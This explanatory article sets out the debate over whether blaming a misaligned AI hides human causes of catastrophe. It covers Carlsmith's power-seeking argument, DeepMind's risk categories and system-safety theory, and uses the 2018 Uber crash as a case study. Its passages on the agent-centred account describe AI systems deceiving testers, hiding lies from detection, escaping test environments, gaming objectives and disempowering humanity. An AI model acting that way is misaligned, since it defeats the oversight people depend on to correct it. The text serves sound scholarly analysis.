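# Does blaming a misaligned AI hide the human causes of an AI catastrophe? The sociotechnical critique and the replies to it

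## What is the agent-centred account of AI catastrophe?

The agent-centred account of AI catastrophe explains how AI could harm a whole society, or all of humanity, mainly through the behaviour of the AI itself. In this account, one system or a group of systems pursues goals its makers did not intend, and people fail to stop it. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed the account since the 2010s, and Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI developers, has based part of its safety planning on it. Its critics come from AI ethics, science and technology studies, and system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its management and regulators. They object that the account hides the companies, managers, deployment choices, incentives and laws that would also have to fail before an AI could do such damage.

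Both sides of the debate use three terms. An *agent* here is a system that makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of an objective, using some model of the world. A program that books a trip by comparing flights, buying a ticket and checking the departure time is an agent, but a thermostat is not. *Misalignment* is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended, as when a customer-service model closes complaints without solving them because its training rewarded closed complaints. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, for instance because it has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers.

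*Misuse* is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as when a hacker has a model write code to shut down a power station. *Structural risk* is harm arising from incentives, competition or interactions among many actors, where no single agent is at fault. If five companies each cut a month of testing because they expect the others to, the resulting danger is structural. A *sociotechnical system* is a technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives through which it operates. An airliner in service is an example, since its safety depends on the aircraft, the crew, the maintenance firm, the airline's timetable and the certifying authority.

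### The argument from power-seeking

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, sets out the agent-centred account step by step. Carlsmith argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so an agent that plans well and understands its situation has a reason to gain power and keep it, whatever it ultimately wants. Carlsmith thinks this separates AI from other dangerous technology. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. An agent with the wrong objective could be working against the people who want to contain it, possibly with more skill than they have.

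He calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and the fault lies in the system's objectives. An AI that tries to make money on the stock market and misjudges a share price has failed, but it is not misaligned. He compares that AI to an employee who gives a bad presentation, and a misaligned one to an employee who steals from the company.

The argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. They plan, in the sense given above. They also have what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that their models of the world are good enough to represent what gaining power over people would achieve. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, plans but lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the board. Carlsmith sets out six premises, each conditional on the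 ones before it, and gives each a probability of holding by 2070. The right-hand column below gives an interpretation of his text, not his own labels.

| Premise | Probability | What it turns on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems. | 65% | The technology |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | People: buyers, companies, states |
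| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | The model, and the judgement of whoever deploys it |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | The model, and people who deployed it or ignored earlier warnings |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | The model's capabilities, and people's failure to correct it |
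| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic and lasting loss of what humanity's future could have been worth. | 95% | A judgement of value |

Multiplying the probabilities of the premises gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He asks readers not to put much weight on any of these numbers, since the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises.

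The incentives in Premise 2 include more than demand for dangerous agents themselves. Carlsmith says that if people want tables and the only cheap wood burns easily, there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. Similarly, companies might build strategically aware planners only because that is the cheapest way to get useful automation.

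Carlsmith spends a chapter on why anyone would deploy a system that will turn against its users. One might expect people to avoid such systems, as they would avoid flying if planes could not be made reliable. He answers that the dangerous systems will be useful and will pass their tests, either because they behave well until circumstances change or because they deceive their testers. The people deciding whether to deploy them will be weighing profit, prestige and the fear that a rival will deploy first. The harm from a disaster falls mostly on others, as with carbon emissions. Safety work takes time, so a company in a race has a reason to shorten it, which gives its competitors a reason to do the same. The chance that at least one developer is careless grows with the number of developers. Carlsmith allows that a system might break out of its test environment before anyone decides to release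 it, which he calls unintentional deployment, but he puts less weight on this.

Carlsmith expects that some problems will show up after deployment as "warning shots", early and containable cases of misaligned power-seeking in weaker systems. He gives three reasons why these may not be enough to prevent a catastrophe. First, noticing a problem does not solve it, and a developer who penalises a model for lying may only teach it to tell lies that nobody detects. Second, more capable systems will be better at predicting which behaviour gets them caught, so the warnings may stop while the fault remains. Third, some developers will continue despite the warnings. But he also notes that people could respond with recalls, new laws, international agreements or even bans, and that accidents did much to reduce the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States.

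His estimate therefore depends a good deal on how people behave. The probabilities of the first three premises multiply to about 21 per cent, and premises 4 and 5 reduce that to about 5 per cent. Some of that reduction reflects limits on what the systems could do, but much of it reflects his expectation that societies would heed warnings, that companies would have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes, and that the world might still recover after one. This version of the argument does take account of human institutions, which let the agent out or fail to get it back under control, but the harm itself comes from the agent.

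In a footnote, Carlsmith considers a developer who thinks it somewhat or even highly likely that a system will seek power, does not want it to, and deploys it anyway. Carlsmith counts the resulting behaviour as "unintended" and concedes that this "isn't particularly principled". This puts a disaster that the developer foresaw and accepted in the same category as one that nobody expected.

Shorter versions of the argument include less about the role of people. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking*, reduces it to four steps: some AI systems will be capable enough to pose the risk; some of those will develop misaligned goals; some of the misaligned ones will seek power; and this will end in human disempowerment. An appendix matches her claims to Carlsmith's premises but lists none beside his second, which concerns incentives.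 The omission follows from her purpose of reviewing the evidence on misalignment and power-seeking, and she notes that other routes to catastrophe exist. Still, someone who read only this version would learn very little about how people contribute to the catastrophe.

Hadshar found mixed evidence for the claims about the model itself. The evidence was strong for specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its objective as written but not as intended. For example, an agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle and crash because this scored more points than finishing the race. The evidence was weaker for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it afterwards. In one demonstration, the cheese was always in the upper right corner of a maze during training, and the agent learned to head for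 the corner instead of the cheese. For power-seeking, Hadshar found good theoretical arguments, including formal proofs about simplified agents, but no convincing case in a real-world system. In October 2023, she called the evidence as a whole "concerning but inconclusive", an assessment that applies to the systems of that time.

One of her examples of specification gaming is a healthcare screening system, deployed in 2019, that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients' care, the system rated them as healthier than equally ill white patients. Somebody chose cost as the thing to predict, so the case is a small-scale version of the dispute, which is about whether to describe such failures as a system gaming its objective or as an organisation choosing a bad one.

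### DeepMind's four kinds of risk

Google DeepMind's working plans place the same emphasis on the agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company means to prevent harms large enough to damage humanity as a whole. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It distinguishes four areas of risk and names a "key driver" for each.

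In misuse, the user is an adversary who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. In misalignment, the AI is an adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that pass human checking. (Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias the model has absorbed in training.) Mistakes are harms that the system causes without realising it, because the real world is complex. An agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks come from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems, and are driven by "incentives, culture, etc." A harm counts as structural only if no change to any one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would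 have prevented it.

The risks are grouped by how they can be addressed, not by who is to blame. A developer can deal with hostile users by restricting access and watching for abuse. For a misaligned model, Shah and colleagues propose better oversight during training and, in case that fails, treating the model as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and monitored actions. The paper focuses on these two areas and leaves mistakes and structural risks out of scope. Shah and colleagues argue that mistakes can be handled with standard safety engineering, such as testing and staged release, which has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely. They call structural risks "a much bigger category", where each risk often needs its own approach and progress often requires norms and institutions that a single developer cannot create.

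This is a decision about what one company's technical researchers can usefully work on. Shah and colleagues say that technical solutions are only half of the picture, and they ask for shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. But the decision matters for the critique because, in the two areas that get a detailed plan, the adversary is someone or something other than the developer.

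### The developer's intention as the yardstick

Misuse and misalignment, as DeepMind defines them, are both departures from what the developer wanted. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already used this standard in setting out a research programme for preventing accidents in machine learning. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had a certain objective or task in mind, but the system that people built and deployed for it "produced harmful and unexpected results". Its running example is an office cleaning robot, which may knock over a vase because going through it is quicker, or switch off its own vision because its reward depends on seeing no mess.

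"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, traces accidents to three sources: the designer wrote down the wrong objective, had a good one that took too much time or money to check often, or had the right one but trained the system on poor data or with too weak a model. The faults belong to engineers rather than to an adversary, and the paper deliberately avoids talk of superintelligent machines. But almost all the humans who can err in this account are designers. For example, cleaning strategies learned in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor, so Amodei and colleagues look for a robot that recognises the change and copes with it. They do not discuss the person who decided to send an office robot to a factory. They support work on policy, security, fairness and economics, but treat these as separate subjects.

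DeepMind's definitions use the developer's intention as the standard, which makes the developer's own conduct hard to classify. Suppose a manager knows that the tests are incomplete but orders the release anyway, and the model then does serious harm. Under these definitions, this is not misuse, because no user acted against the developer's wishes. It is not structural either, because a different decision by one person would have prevented it. If the model acted "knowingly", the event counts as misalignment, and that description leaves out the manager. Shah and colleagues say that their four areas overlap and do not cover everything, so this gap does not contradict their account.

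Grey and Segerie (2025) give more attention to human causes in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter. They sort risks by who or what bears primary responsibility: people for misuse, AI systems for misalignment, and the interaction of AI with society for what they call systemic risk. They also list "risk amplifiers", including races between developers, failures of coordination, and corporate indifference, which they describe as companies accepting known risks when profits are at stake. They expect most real disasters to combine several causes. But an amplifier only makes a disaster more likely or worse, and the AI system still bears primary responsibility in a case of misalignment.

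In the manager's case, the critics would start by asking who set the release date, what the testers had reported and to whom, what the competitors were doing, and whether any regulator had the power to intervene. They want to know what the agent-centred account leaves out when it describes the event as the act of a misaligned model.

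## Who makes the critique, and what exactly do they claim?

The critics include safety engineers, computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and a former White House science adviser. They all want the explanation of a catastrophe to include people like the manager who orders a release before testing is complete, but for different reasons. Their work contains four claims, often in the same paragraph. A reader can accept one and reject the rest, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The wording below is an interpretation, because the critics do not lay out their arguments in this form.

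| Claim | Premises | Conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incompleteness | Whether a model does harm depends on how it interacts with users, organisations and regulators. The agent-centred account describes mainly the model. | The account leaves out part of what produces the harm. |
| Causal selection | A catastrophe has many necessary conditions. Calling it the work of a misaligned AI picks one of them. Being necessary does not set that one apart, since the others are necessary too. | Whoever picks the model as "the cause" owes a reason for the choice. |
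| Responsibility | People blame what they take to be the cause. The account names a machine, which cannot answer for anything. | The people who built, released and supervised the machine escape blame that they deserve. |
| Remedy | Money and law follow the accepted description of a problem. The account describes a fault in models. Better models would not prevent much of the harm. | Too much money and law goes into fixing models. |

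### The model as one part of a system

The incompleteness claim comes from engineering. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, take it from Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety. In her view, safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how parts interact and no part has it by itself. For example, nobody can tell whether a road junction is safe by inspecting one car or one traffic light. Accidents happen when nobody adequately enforces the limits that keep the parts from interacting dangerously, and the parts include people and procedures as well as software.

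Dobbe and colleagues criticize value alignment, the project of building systems that learn what people want and act on it. They argue that it treats questions people have not settled (indeterminacy) as questions whose answers the system does not yet know (uncertainty). Suppose a city wants a program to allocate school places. The program cannot learn from parents' behavior whether short journeys matter more than socially mixed classrooms, because the city has not decided. Dobbe and colleagues call such decisions hard choices, and they want developers to give the people affected a way to object before and after the system goes into use.

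This argument about values is a weaker objection to the agent-centred account than the argument about emergent safety is, because people who disagree about school places can still agree that they do not want an AI to disempower them.

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, applied the same engineering ideas to the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments had requested this survey of the evidence at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and 96 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025 under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, published his response about a week later. He begins with the report's glossary, which defines a "system" as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, and "safety" as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. The definition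 of a system leaves out the user, the operator and the organisation. Dobbe argues that anyone who defines a system this way will overlook remedies that lie outside it, such as staff training, operating procedures or a ban on a particular use.

He also thinks that the writers mistake reliability for safety. A reliable component does its job consistently, which engineers can check by testing the component on its own. Dobbe, following Leveson, argues that reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A facial recognition system that works perfectly can help someone persecute a minority, while aircraft fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts because crews get fresh measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

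The facial recognition example is a case of misuse, which is already a separate risk in DeepMind's scheme. The forecasting example is more useful because it shows people compensating for a model's errors. But a weather model does not try to hide its errors from the pilot, and the agent-centred account is about systems that might.

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, had found a similar problem in research on fair algorithms. Computer scientists routinely use abstraction, which means treating a program as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to courts and employers, so a researcher who looks for it inside the box is making a mistake. They describe five "traps" that follow from this mistake:

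- The framing trap is leaving out part of the system that has to be fair.
- The portability trap is moving a tool into a setting where its assumptions fail.
- The formalism trap is expecting a formula to capture a contested idea such as discrimination.
- The ripple effect trap is forgetting that a new tool changes how people around it behave.
- The solutionism trap is assuming that the answer must be a piece of technology.

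Their example of the framing trap is software that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The designers may guarantee that the scores, used as recommended, produce only a small racial disparity. But judges decide who stays in jail, and they do not always follow the scores. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 20 of every 100 Black defendants and 20 of every 100 white defendants. If a judge follows all of these recommendations for Black defendants but only half for white defendants, the court detains 20 Black defendants and 10 white ones, an unfair outcome even though the guarantee about the tool was correct. The paper is about fairness and does not discuss catastrophe, but a test of whether an AI is safe to release can fail in the same way if it assumes that someone will read the alarms.

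The best-known version of the incompleteness claim is about misuse. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives the example of a hacker who asks a language model for a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is close and ask the reader to open the attachment. Nothing in that text is malicious. The harm is in the attachment, which the hacker never shows to the model, so a model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

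They make the same point about biology, where most of a bioterrorist's questions would be ordinary questions about laboratory work. The point also applies to disinformation, since a propagandist can ask for an accurate news summary and add the misleading context later.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that this argument is mainly about misuse and applies less strongly to accidents and to reward hacking, a form of specification gaming. They also allow exceptions such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. These limits matter because the phishing argument depends on the model lacking context, whereas a misaligned model may have all the relevant context and act badly anyway. An agent that wrote the email, built the malicious page and took over the victim's account would have the whole context. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such a fully automated attack and say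 that people need early warning of it.

Other safety engineers are less dismissive of work on models. McDermid, Jia and Habli's *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) distinguishes "downstream" safety, which engineers assess in the setting where a system is used, from "upstream" safety, which concerns a model's general abilities, such as evading human control. A downstream assessment of a self-driving car must cover road layout, speed limits and weather.

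The incompleteness claim gains support when the same model causes harm in one organisation but not in another, or when harm occurs even though every component worked as designed. A model that behaved dangerously under every arrangement people tried would be evidence against the claim. Hardly anyone disputes its weakest form. Carlsmith includes incentives among his premises, and Shah and colleagues call technical work half of the picture. People disagree about how much adding the other half would change.

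### The match and the oxygen

Someone strikes a match in a barn and the barn burns down. The fire needed the match, but it also needed oxygen, dry hay and no one nearby with a bucket of water. Yet almost everyone would say that the match caused it. Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for picking one of an event's many necessary conditions and calling it "the cause".

People tend to name as the cause whatever was unusual, or whatever somebody could have done differently. Oxygen is nearly always present, so nobody mentions it. But suppose a factory keeps air out of a chamber because its machines constantly throw off sparks. If a seal breaks and the chamber burns, investigators will say the leak caused the fire. The chemistry is the same as in the barn, but oxygen is unusual in that chamber.

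The same point applies to Carlsmith's argument about AI. The catastrophe he describes requires all six of his premises to hold, so the incentives to build and deploy dangerous systems are as necessary to it as the misaligned goals. Saying only that a misaligned AI disempowered humanity treats those incentives like the oxygen in the barn. A critic can reply that competition between companies is a product of law and policy, which people can change.

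Dobbe and colleagues come close to this claim when they adopt Leveson's view that accidents result from inadequate control over how people develop, design and operate a system. But "inadequate control" is also a selection from the causes, and a company whose tests missed a serious fault in a model could object that it leaves out the fault. So the claim cannot show that the agent-centred account is false or that a company-centred one would be better. It shows only that the selection needs a reason. Shah and colleagues have a reason for theirs, which is to sort risks by what a developer can do about them. That suits a company planning its own research, but it is less suitable for a government deciding what to regulate.

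Evidence about what would have happened otherwise can help to settle whether it is sensible to emphasize a particular cause. If a routine measure, such as a second signature before release, would have prevented most of the accidents that investigators study (Raji and Dobbe have examined cases of this kind), it is hard to justify playing down its absence. But a very capable model might find a way round whichever safeguard people added. Correcting one human failure would then only change the route to the disaster, and there would be a good reason to single out the model.

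### Who gets the blame?

Dobbe objects to how the 2025 edition discusses "unintended harm". The edition classes unreliability, bias and loss of control as malfunctions, and warns that these can create serious risks even when users intend no harm. Dobbe asks whose intentions are supposed to matter. Ordinary users often cannot tell that a system is malfunctioning. Developers who have seen a type of malfunction before can foresee it, so they are responsible for preventing it.

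Suppose a company knows that its model sometimes invents drug doses but sells it to a hospital anyway, and a nurse acts on an invented dose. Nobody intended the harm, but a description that says only this leaves out that the company knew the model invented doses.

In this argument, the blame moves from the developer to the user, whereas the usual complaint is that people will blame the AI. Dobbe takes the term "moral crumple zone" from M. C. Elish's work on robots. It describes a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that they could hardly have prevented. The argument still applies to the agent-centred account, because Carlsmith's category of "unintended" behaviour also includes disasters that the developer foresaw and accepted.

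Narayanan and Kapoor describe another way for developers to escape blame. If safety were a property of models, a company would be liable only when a model's safety guarantees failed. They think the idea has lasted partly because this limit would be so convenient for developers. In their view, developers should bear some of the costs of the bad uses of AI because they profit from the good ones, though they admit the law has no means of enforcing this.

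None of these authors tests whether describing an AI as misaligned shifts blame from the company to the AI. An experimenter could tell one group that an AI deceived its testers and another that a company released an AI that had deceived its testers, then ask both how much they blame the company. If courts and regulators came to accept misalignment as an excuse, that would be evidence too. But hearing that a company built something that could turn on them might instead make people angrier with the company.

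### Where the money and the law should go

Lazar and Nelson (2023) make the remedy claim in *AI safety on whose terms?*, an editorial in *Science*. Seth Lazar is a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson had been acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. They noted that big AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from existing systems. The British government had just committed £100 million to a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson called the technical agenda inadequate and concluded that only a sociotechnical approach could limit current and potential dangers. This implies that technical work would not be enough even if it achieved everything its researchers hoped for.

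Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to sit where an attacker uses the model's output. For example, email scanners and lists of blocked addresses stop phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. They would keep red teaming, in which testers attack a model to see what it can be made to do, but use it mainly to learn what attackers will soon be able to do. They think outsiders should lead it, because a developer has little reason to look hard for a danger it cannot fix.

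Dobbe bases the most drastic remedy on what Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". An engineer who wants to add a lane to a bridge must check that the steel will bear the weight. A programmer faces no such limit and can keep adding functions until nobody understands the whole program. When the program goes wrong, a company under commercial pressure tends to patch it with more software instead of redesigning it.

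Dobbe thinks general-purpose AI is the extreme case. Even its developers do not understand how the models work inside. They also expect other companies to build products on these models, which moves the programmers further from the people who know the hospital or power station where the product will run. He regards much of current safety work, such as filters and further training on human feedback, as more patching. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and suggests that, for many safety-critical jobs, people should use simpler systems or none.

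This part of Dobbe's argument is about the technology as well as the organisations around it. Models have inner workings that nobody understands, which worries alignment researchers too. If Dobbe is right about the curse of flexibility, the properties of models matter a great deal, although he would respond by using fewer models, while alignment researchers mostly try to improve them.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. The fire example supports him, because fire officers restrict matches, which are easier to control than oxygen. Whether a cause is the best one to fix depends on how much harm each measure prevents and what it costs, not on whether there are other causes.

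The claim that law already focuses too much on models is easier to check, and the evidence is mixed. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares two American documents. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated safety as a matter of audits, limits on data use and protection from discrimination. California's bill SB 1047 aimed to stop certain models from causing mass casualties or great financial damage. Wang also points to the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI.

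Budgets are harder to judge. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report that some alignment researchers deny getting more than their share of resources, and that people disagree about how much funding one kind of work takes money from the other. If the two do not compete for money, the remedy claim is much less urgent.

### Is the catastrophe itself hype?

The critics disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is likely enough to deserve attention. Bristow and colleagues set out to show that "AI ethics" and "AI alignment" are not two opposing camps, and they found a good deal of common ground, including worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability. But they also found that the two groups differ over out-of-control agents. Alignment researchers generally expect that people will eventually be able to build agents they cannot control. Bristow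 and colleagues reported in 2024 that people on the ethics side thought this had a negligible chance of happening in the foreseeable future, if it was possible at all. Some of them called the fear "criti-hype" or a "wishful worry", meaning a problem it would be nice to have instead of the actual ones.

An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc (2023) after the Bletchley Park summit described the discussion there as looking increasingly like "safety washing". Narayanan and Kapoor, who have since argued for seeing AI as normal technology, also doubt the more dramatic scenarios. Lazar and Nelson, by contrast, ask for a sociotechnical approach partly to limit dangers that have not yet appeared. Dobbe does not estimate the chance of a takeover, and his points about reliability and foreseeable malfunction do not depend on one. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the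 Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that misalignment is a governance problem and occurs in existing systems, but presents this as a complement to technical research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues for judging all efforts to prevent harm from AI on their merits, whether the harm is extinction or bias.

This disagreement affects what the critique can mean. Critics who think catastrophe is hype object that the scenarios distract people from bias, surveillance and bad working conditions. That may be right, but it is different from objecting that the scenarios hide the human causes of a catastrophe. The second objection makes sense only if a catastrophe could happen, so the four claims are most relevant to AI catastrophe when they come from people who think the risk is real.

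Other people object to any broadening of the word "safety". Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* quotes Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, who called it a "purposeful confusion of terms" to put the survival of civilisation and the diversity of generated pictures under one heading. His complaint is about which harms count as safety problems. It does not rebut the engineers' argument, because they would ask about management and regulation even if extinction were the only harm that mattered.

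### What changed in the 2026 edition?

Dobbe complained that the 2025 international report listed risks without explaining how its writers chose them. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), explains the choice but moves further from the broad view of safety he wanted. It narrows its scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio, Clare and colleagues expected other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel, to cover the wider effects.

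The 2026 edition gives institutions a prominent place. In its executive summary, Bengio and colleagues say that the risks are hard to manage for technical and institutional reasons. Developers have incentives to keep important information to themselves, and the pace of development pressures them to favour speed over risk management. The 2025 edition had already mentioned secrecy and competition, as Dobbe acknowledged. He also regretted that the 2025 executive summary left out system safety, and the 2026 summary does not mention system safety either.

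Little has changed on foreseeable malfunction. Bengio and colleagues still classify both unreliability and loss of control as malfunctions. Their glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. This specifies whose intentions count but not who should have foreseen the failure. Their definition of misalignment is broader than DeepMind's because the intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole.

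Several of the critics took part in the new edition, Narayanan and Nelson as senior advisers, Kapoor in the writing group and Dobbe as an informal reviewer, although the report does not necessarily represent their views. Dobbe had also criticised treating technical and social measures separately, because accidents often come from how the two interact. Bengio and colleagues recommend layers of independent safeguards, so that one can hold when another fails, but still cover technical safeguards and societal resilience in separate sections.

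## How does system safety explain an accident?

Dobbe and several other critics of the agent-centred account rely on Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which is based on her view that accidents result from inadequate control.

A *loss* is an outcome that people want to prevent, such as a train killing a motorist at a level crossing. A *hazard* is a state of the system that, under bad enough conditions, leads to a loss, such as open barriers in front of an approaching train. Nobody gets hurt if the road is empty, but the railway cannot control who is on the road, so it has to prevent the hazard itself. A *safety constraint* is a requirement that prevents the hazard. In this case, the barriers must be down before the train arrives and stay down until it has passed.

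A *controller* is whoever or whatever enforces the constraint. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) lists four things a controller needs. The signaller at the crossing needs a goal that includes the constraint, a means of acting (the switch that moves the barriers), feedback (a view of the line), and a model of how the system behaves (how long a train takes to arrive). Her control can go wrong in four ways. She might raise the barriers in front of a train, forget to lower them, lower them too late, or raise them after one train has passed when another is coming. Leveson argues that such errors often happen because the controller's model does not match reality, as when the signaller wrongly believes the company has cancelled the second train.

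Controllers form a hierarchy. The railway company controls the signaller through rules, training and rotas, and a regulator controls the company through licences and inspections. Both need the same four things as the signaller. For example, a company that never hears about near misses will keep believing its rotas are safe.

### Chains of failures and normal accidents

An older way to explain an accident is to trace a chain of events back to a root cause. For example, a tank overflowed because the operator did nothing, because the alarm stayed silent, because a sensor broke. The obvious remedy is a better sensor or a spare one. Leveson objects, in Dobbe's summary, that people who look for chains tend to find technical faults and operator errors and to overlook the wider conditions that will produce the next accident. Some accidents also happen without any part breaking.

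Thinking in chains can also lead people to underestimate risk. Suppose that a car's driving software misses one hazard in 1,000 and its human supervisor misses one in 100. Multiplying these suggests that both will miss only one in 100,000, but this holds only if their mistakes are independent. A supervisor who has watched the software work for months may stop looking at the road, so she misses more hazards precisely because the software misses so few. (Carlsmith's conditional probabilities avoid this particular mistake.)

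The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some complex systems, parts that all work properly will sooner or later interact in a way nobody foresaw. He called the resulting accidents "normal" because their possibility is built into the system, even if they are rare. Leveson agrees that accidents come from interactions, but she is more hopeful about preventing them. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Kroll, Smart and colleagues describe a dispute over whether extra controls make a system safer or just add complexity and therefore risk. They accept Leveson's answer, which is that a control helps if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the whole system and keep checking it against that model. It is even better to redesign the system to remove the hazard, for example with a bridge that carries the road over the railway.

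### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published a timeline from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its radar first detected Herzberg.

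| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | By turns an unknown object and a vehicle, either standing still or driving along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, at first standing still, then riding along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, standing partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around her |
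| 1.2 | A bicycle, fully in the car's path | The software holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | A bicycle, still in the car's path | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | – | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 miles per hour |

The software predicted where an object would go partly from the object's past positions. But whenever it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded that history and treated her as a new object. It also used typical goals to predict movement, so it predicted that a vehicle or a bicycle in a lane would continue along that lane. Uber's engineers had not included the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

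The engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the danger and the operator had a chance to take over. It did not alert her when the delay began. If braking within the limit could still prevent the collision after the delay, the car would brake. If it could only make the impact less severe, the car would sound an alarm and slow down gradually.

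The Volvo's own emergency braking system could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not designed to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its own system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course and found that the standard car either stopped in time or slowed down a lot.

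This part of the case supports both Perrow and Leveson. Simply leaving the second braking system on could have created new dangers, as Perrow would have expected. But after the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked out with Volvo which system should take priority in which circumstances, and both systems then ran together.

The car reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. It mostly did what its engineers had designed it to do, so a search for broken parts would have found very little.

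The operator had a clear view of Herzberg. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and react in time to prevent the crash. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it.

### Who was controlling the operator?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It attributed all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight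 of testing.

Safety culture is a vague term for the values, attitudes and skills that shape how an organisation handles safety. The evidence in this case was that the test unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber then introduced a simpler tablet, gave both jobs to one person and used the staff this freed to run more cars. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. On the night of the crash, the operator was looking down towards her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand, and Uber had given her a performance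 award.

The table below arranges the NTSB's findings as a STAMP control structure, with the highest level first. This arrangement is an interpretation, and the board did not present its findings this way.

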